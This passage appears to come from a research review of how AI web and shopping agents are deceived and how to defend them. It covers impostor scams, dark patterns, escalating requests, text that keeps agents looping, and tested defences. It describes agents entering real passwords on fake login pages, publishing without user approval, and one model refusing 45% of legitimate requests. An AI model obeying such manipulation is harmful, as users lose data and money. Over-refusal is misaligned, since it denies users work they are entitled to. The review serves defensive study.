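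On the Chinese half of the tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model. On the English half, which didn't include GPT-6, they ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. These rates combine leaked data with lost money, so they don't show how often the agents leaked data. Monetary losses, which are also reported separately, averaged ¥3,536 per task for Qwen3-8B and ¥67 for GPT-6. He and colleagues describe a recurring data leak in which the agent opened a fake login page and entered the real password from the password manager.

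When language models wrote the plans instead, the best of them succeeded only 31.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3% for the human plans. The models were given only a subject area and a difficulty level. Their plans had the impostor ask for implausibly large sums at once, refer to facts about the user that didn't exist and make little emotional appeal, so the gap can't show how much gradual escalation contributed. It also doesn't mean that models are poor at designing attacks, since the ones in AgentPhishing became much more effective once they received feedback.

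### Whether small requests lead to large ones

People who have granted a small request tend to be more willing to grant a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. Scammers use this effect. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) describes attacks that gradually increase pressure and commitment instead of asking for sensitive information at the start. In the tests by He and colleagues, some impostors asked for a trivial fee first and thousands later.

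He and colleagues attribute the success of this approach to agents judging each request separately, without adding up the risk. Commitment is almost the opposite, because a committed agent agrees to the larger payment partly because it made the smaller one. The benchmark does not test whether an impostor's large request succeeds more often when small ones come before it, which would distinguish the two explanations.

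It does show that a long build-up isn't always necessary. In the easiest tasks, the impostor knew almost nothing about the user and made at most three requests, but the human-written plans succeeded 72.5% of the time against Qwen3-8B. Against most models, success rose sharply at the third of four difficulty levels. At that level, agents could no longer contact the people involved, and the impostor knew more and made more requests. Any of these three changes could be responsible.

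*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested an appeal to an earlier commitment more directly. An agent built on Qwen3-4B, another small model, first agreed to help prepare a factual brief. A second agent then proposed publishing the brief, which the user had not approved. When the second agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason to publish, the first requested publication in 58 of 60 cases (96.7%), compared with 26 of 60 (43.3%) without that appeal. This experiment did not test disclosure of personal data either.

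The difference is large, but the earlier agreement may not have caused it. With no previous conversation, the agent requested publication in all 60 cases, so having agreed to something did not by itself make it more compliant. In the example that Boots prints, the appeal also replaced a sentence asking the agent to review the proposal on its merits, so the version without the appeal may have encouraged caution. The version with the appeal wrongly stated that the agreement supported publication, and an agent that believed this would think it had permission.

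Each attack in AgentPhishing was a single message, so the "commitment" cannot be a response to earlier steps. The messages mentioned shared work that the agents had not done. An employee would probably remember whether last week's meeting took place, but an agent that sees only one email has no memory of it and may accept the sender's account. Inventing a history also takes an attacker less effort than building one over many messages.

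Agents in the tests by He and colleagues failed partly because they did not verify identities. In half of the tasks, the agent could have exposed the impostor by contacting the real person or looking at the user's records. But even DeepSeek-v4, which checked most often, checked fewer than a third of the claims it could have. Differences in checking do not explain why some models resisted deception better than others, however. On the Chinese tasks, attacks on DeepSeek-v4 succeeded 75.0% of the time, while GPT-6 was the hardest to deceive even though it checked only 13.8% of claims. General caution may have protected some models, since GPT-5.4, which also did well on those tasks, refused 45% of legitimate requests in a separate test.

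An agent also needs to check what its user has allowed, even when it knows who is asking. In Boots's experiment, the software had confirmed the second agent's identity, and the first agent still asked to publish the brief. The first agent could not learn what its user had allowed from the sender's identity or the earlier agreement.

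## Defences that have been tested

An operator can try to protect an agent by changing its instructions, training the model, correcting a page before the agent acts, or limiting what the agent can spend. Warnings are the easiest to add, but their effects have mostly been modest. The best results so far come from software that makes an agent check its search before buying, software that removes unwanted extras from a page, and spending limits that a page can't change. The last two work even if the operator doesn't know whether a bias caused the mistake.

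### Warnings and advice in the instructions

Cuvin and colleagues tested a warning that described six kinds of dark pattern, with examples, and told agents to avoid them. They gave it to four of their agents, built on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 600 generated DECEPTICON tasks, the patterns worked 74.7% of the time on average without the warning and 62.7% with it. The published 12% reduction is in percentage points, and amounts to about a sixth of the original rate. The share of tasks the agents completed also rose, from 23.4% to 42.6%.

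The warning helped mainly against urgency and social proof, which are easy to see on a page. But some agents recognised a trick and went along with it anyway. One noticed that the site had preselected express shipping for almost $10, called this a bit pricey and continued towards the checkout. Faulty reasoning was the most common failure among agents that had a defence, and more information about dark patterns would probably not have prevented it.

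Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, gave the same kind of warning to an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna. On TrickyArena pages with one dark pattern, the pattern worked 17.0% of the time with the warning and 29.5% without it, and the agent completed as many tasks either way. On pages with several patterns, at least one worked 50.0% of the time with the warning and 54.4% without it, a difference of three cases out of 68.

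Advice about how to reason can help some models and harm others. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu ran trials in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and in some of them they told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. With that instruction, accuracy rose by 30.1 percentage points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, hardly changed for Sonnet 4.6, and fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5.

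Reading more doesn't explain these results. GLM-5 opened documents supporting the right answer barely more often than before, while MiniMax opened them 7 points more often and still did worse. GLM-5 also gained more from the instruction than the 21.2 points it had lost through the user's wrong suggestion, so the instruction may have improved its overall work. Xiao and Yu did not test the instruction on agents that had inherited a record of failed searches, so these trials provide no direct evidence about sunk cost.

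Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing sunk cost in *CogBias*. They used questions from Malberg and colleagues to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B for sunk cost, being swayed by an irrelevant number, ignoring how common something is, and preferring to leave things as they are. Instructions meant to counter these biases lowered accuracy by 4.4%. Similar instructions greatly reduced a different bias, choosing whichever survey answer comes first.

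The 4.4% figure combines four biases, so it doesn't isolate the effect on sunk cost. Still, operators can't assume that telling a model to avoid a bias will make it do so. The instruction that reduced bankruptcies at the slot machine stated that stopping was the best choice. An operator can give such an instruction only when it already knows the best choice.

### A second look before acting

A second model can check each page and flag the elements the agent should avoid. With this help, the patterns in DECEPTICON worked 46.1% of the time, 28.6 percentage points less than with no defence, and the agents completed 58.3% of the tasks.

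The defence would probably do less in practice. Cuvin and colleagues assumed a perfect detector, so the agent always received the right advice for the trick on the page. When they tested four real detectors separately, these identified the pattern at some point in 63% to 73% of tasks, or 68% on average. If agents benefited only in those tasks, and by the same amount on average, the reduction would shrink to about

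0.68 × 28.6 = 19 percentage points

The checking model also gave blunt advice, telling the agent to pick any other item without such a message when a page used urgency or social proof. The defence reduced the effect of these two kinds of pattern the most, but the same rule would make an agent reject a good product because of an accurate bestseller label. The checking model was least useful against misdirection, such as a question with a double negative. Agents that had its advice did worse on misdirection than those that had only the general warning, perhaps because knowing that a question is misleading doesn't tell an agent which answer to give.

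Yang and colleagues tested a checking model on TrickyArena pages with one pattern, where it made little difference (the manipulation rate was 27.3% with it and 29.5% without it). On Shi and colleagues' shopping tasks, it cut the manipulation rate from 37.5% to 12.4%, but task completion also fell from 47.6% to 35.2%.

An agent can also check its own work at set points. Li and colleagues built this into the software around their CAVEAT agents. Before browsing, the model writes down the user's requirements, which then stay fixed. Before buying, it can call a tool that prompts it to show, from what it has seen in the shop, that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change its choice. The table shows how often agents then bought the best product from a shop that steered them towards other products.

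| Shop and model | No help | Same advice as a prompt | Fixed requirements and checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| General shop, GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Shop with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The agents took 2.3 times as many steps and 2.6 times as long as they did without help. Extra effort alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the prompt nearly doubled the number of steps but helped much less. In the large shop, the checking tool alone raised the rate to 66.7%, compared with 6.7% for the fixed requirements. This is consistent with Sol's earlier failures there, which all came from stopping on the first of 88 pages. Each large-shop figure in the table comes from only 15 runs.

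A tool that makes an agent justify stopping could also make the agent easier to keep busy with false claims that work remains. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Training a model to resist

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained a separate model to judge whether the target of each proposed click is legitimate, given a screenshot, the task and the click's position. The agent may click only if the model approves. In training, they weighted the penalty for approving a deceptive click 10 times as heavily as the penalty for rejecting a legitimate one. In a second stage, another model turned the remaining errors into brief written advice.

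The researchers tested this defence on 200 tasks using screenshots of web pages. It reduced the share of tasks in which UI-TARS 1.5 7B, the agent that had been deceived most often, made a deceptive click from 23.5% to 1.5%, and raised the share it completed from 43.5% to 58.0%. A smaller checking model prevented every deceptive click, but the agent then completed only 35.5% of the tasks, probably because the checker rejected too many legitimate clicks.

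For the two other agents, the checking model helped mostly by rejecting useless clicks, which would make a weak agent more capable even if nobody were trying to deceive it. Without the checking model, GLM-4.6V-Flash made a deceptive click in only 4% of tasks, mainly because it clicked on nothing useful in about 86.5%. With it, the agent completed 60.5% of tasks, up from 9.5%.

This also complicates the comparison between the two stages. For Qwen3-VL 4B, training alone raised the rate of deceptive clicks from 2.0% to 5.5%, and the written advice alone raised it to 4.5%. Together they reduced it to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first increase to overconfidence. But the trained version also found the right target far more often (28.0% of tasks, up from 6.5%). Among tasks in which the agent clicked either the right target or the deceptive one, the deceptive share fell:

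- before training: 2.0 / (2.0 + 6.5) = 24%
- after training: 5.5 / (5.5 + 28.0) = 16%

The tests covered the same four types of deception as the training data, so they don't show how the system would handle a new type. The written advice lowered the rate of deceptive clicks from 25.0% to 19.4% in a commercial model that was not used to produce it. This benefit did not extend to other websites. When Yang and colleagues used the advice on TrickyArena without the trained model, the patterns worked more often than with no defence (34.1% compared with 29.5% on pages with one pattern, and 64.7% compared with 54.4% on pages with several).

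Li and colleagues instead trained the model that does the shopping. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced in a separate simulated environment. Then they let Qwen shop for laptops in the CAVEAT shop and trained it on what Sol would have done in the situations Qwen reached. On 16 tasks involving other products, the trained model bought the best one in 11 of 48 runs (22.9%), compared with 2 of 48 (4.2%) for the original model. Both models had the fixed requirements and the checking tool.

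On four tasks from a short-stay booking site, the trained model succeeded in 2 of 12 runs and the original model succeeded in none. The training therefore helped with new products and perhaps slightly with a new kind of site. But the test sites used the same eight steering methods as the laptop shop, and neither study shows that trained resistance extends to a kind of trick absent from training.

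### Changing a model's internal activity

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias from inside Llama and Qwen. They gave each model many pairs of prompts, one recommending a mental shortcut and the other cautioning against it, and recorded the average difference in internal activity. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted some of that difference:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the average difference and α sets how much of it to subtract. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32% overall, and by 27.9% for the group of biases that includes sunk cost. Llama's scores on 25 unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Qwen's fell by 19 percentage points at the setting chosen for the group that includes sunk cost, which is a large loss for a moderate reduction in bias.

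It is also doubtful that the method removed a bias. Subtracting the learned patterns of activity was only 1.6% better at reducing biased answers than subtracting random patterns. Patterns learned from one group of biases also worked about as well on the others. The effect may therefore come largely from disturbing the model. The models in these tests answered separate questions and did not act as agents. Operators who use a commercial model normally have no access to its internal activity, so they couldn't use the method.

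### Correcting the page before acting

An agent can take the right action and still get the wrong result because of something already on the page. An agent asked to buy a laptop is right to click "buy", but if the shop has added a warranty to the cart, the agent will buy that too. Blocking the click would also stop the laptop purchase. Yang and colleagues developed a program, Veer, that removes the warranty before the agent clicks.

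Before each action, Veer predicts the action's result from the current page and choices made on earlier pages, then compares it with what the user authorised. Veer takes the authorisation only from the user's original request, so nothing on a page can widen it. If the action would exceed that authorisation, Veer plans a series of clicks to correct the page and carries them out, checking after each one that the page has changed as expected. It then returns control to the agent.

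The table shows how often an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed its task without any dark pattern working on it. The first two results columns are for TrickyArena, and the last is for the tasks by Shi and colleagues.

| Defence | One pattern | Several patterns | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.2% | 28.6% |
| Warning | 69.3% | 39.7% | 31.7% |
| Checking model | 62.5% | 42.6% | 29.5% |
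| Written advice learned from errors | 56.8% | 27.9% | 31.4% |
| Veer | 85.2% | 67.6% | 41.0% |

With Veer, the patterns worked in 4.5% of cases on pages with one pattern, 14.7% on pages with several and 0.3% in the shopping tasks. Results also improved when the researchers used DeepSeek V4 Flash or ran Codex as the agent program.

Much of Veer's benefit comes from correcting the page. When Yang and colleagues made it block unauthorised actions instead, the agent's completion rate on tasks with one dark pattern fell from 86.4% to 51.1%. VIGIL, another defence in their comparison, verifies actions before an agent commits to them. It cut the success rate of dark patterns in the shopping tasks to 9.5%, but the agent completed only 10.2% of those tasks.

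Veer also lowered completion in the shopping tasks, from 47.6% to 41.0%. But in two of the seven scenarios, the benchmark specifies no safe way to finish once the site has redirected the agent or raised the price. In the other five, Veer raised completion from 50.2% to 57.3%, and no pattern worked.

This approach is suited to countering tricks that add something the user didn't request. It is less suited to cases where a false bestseller label leads an agent to buy a worse air fryer, because the user authorised buying an air fryer.

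### Limits outside the model

An operator can contain text that prolongs an agent's work without changing the model at all. The simplest way is to cap the number of steps. Suppose a task normally takes 8 steps and the cap is 20. An adversary can then stretch the task to at most

20 / 8 = 2.5 times its normal length

With this cap, a legitimate task that needs 25 steps will fail. Raising the cap to 25 would let it finish, but an adversary could then stretch the shorter task to 3.1 times its normal length.

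A cap on steps also lets token use grow by a larger factor than the number of steps, because later calls process more tokens. With the token counts from the earlier example (5,000 for the first call and 1,000 more for each result), 8 calls process 68,000 tokens and 20 calls process 290,000, or 4.3 times as many. Short tasks get the least protection, since the same cap lets an adversary make a two-step task ten times as long. A token budget fitted to each task avoids both problems.

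Chen and colleagues built such a system in *Bounded Autonomy*. Trusted software outside the model divides the task into fixed parts before work begins and gives each part a single token budget, based on what normal runs have used. Every call to a model or tool goes through this software, which reserves enough tokens for each model call before allowing it. Restarting or replanning doesn't reset the budget.

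The software also checks a trusted record, such as a shop's order database, to decide when each part is finished. Neither the agent nor a page that shows the work as unfinished can change the result.

The researchers compared Qwen3.8-Flash agents with and without these controls on simulated office and customer-service tasks. The table shows average tokens per task under the heaviest version of each attack and how the controls changed the share of tasks completed.

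| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Irrelevant text in up to four results | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Four false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The controls reduced token use most where the attack had increased it most. When there was no attack, agents completed 76% of tasks with or without the controls and used nearly the same number of tokens.

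Strict budgets would have been much more disruptive without a way to recover. When a part runs out of tokens, the system can resume from verified progress using a fixed reserve that it never refills. Without the reserve, the share of tasks completed across all attack strengths fell from 64% to 23% for oversized results, from 58% to 21% for irrelevant text and from 55% to 31% for false errors.

Chen and colleagues did not test text that falsely tells an agent its work is incomplete, like the text in *LoopTrap*. A completion check should defeat such text when the task leaves a record, as a refund does. But no database can show that an agent has read enough about a medical question, and Xu and colleagues thought such open-ended tasks were the most vulnerable. The operator can still set a budget for these tasks, but has to guess how much work they need.

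Limits help only if developers apply them properly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that the main frameworks for building agents already offer caps on turns or repetitions, but developers may leave them out, set them badly or place them outside the loop that needs them. Their program searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. Manual review confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. In one, the software kept calling the model as long as the model kept requesting web searches, and added each exchange to the model's next input. The scan detects only loops visible in the code, so it may have missed others.

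### Asking the user first

A budget limits how much an agent can waste, but it doesn't control what the agent buys or whose data it discloses. An operator can require the user's approval before the agent pays or sends personal information. Nobody appears to have tested this requirement on its own. In the closest study, by Tang, Chen and colleagues, participants avoided more dark patterns when supervising an agent but often couldn't tell what it had checked.

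The request for approval would be more useful if ordinary software prepared it from the order or form, listing every item, the total price and each piece of personal data. An agent that overlooked a donation in the cart would probably leave it out of its own summary too.

### When the cause matters

Telling an agent to ignore past spending helps only if past spending was influencing it. This advice would not help an agent that is obeying a page's request for three more sources or has missed a ticked box. Similarly, changing the internal activity behind a bias helps only if that bias is causing the behaviour, and asking for contrary evidence helps only if the agent has settled on a hypothesis too early.

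Defences against prompt injection assume that agents mistake outside text for instructions. Yang and colleagues tested one called Spotlighting, which separates outside text from trusted instructions. The dark patterns worked about as often with it as without it: 26.1% compared with 29.5% on pages with one pattern, 58.8% compared with 54.4% on pages with several, and 35.6% compared with 37.5% in the shopping tasks. This result would be expected if the agents were mostly overlooking extras or believing the page's claims, rather than mistaking its text for instructions, but it doesn't show that they were biased.

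Budgets, completion checks, page corrections and user approval limit the damage whatever its cause, but they do not improve the agent's judgement, so some harm remains. For example, with a cap of 20 steps, an adversary can still waste 12 steps each time the agent does an 8-step task.
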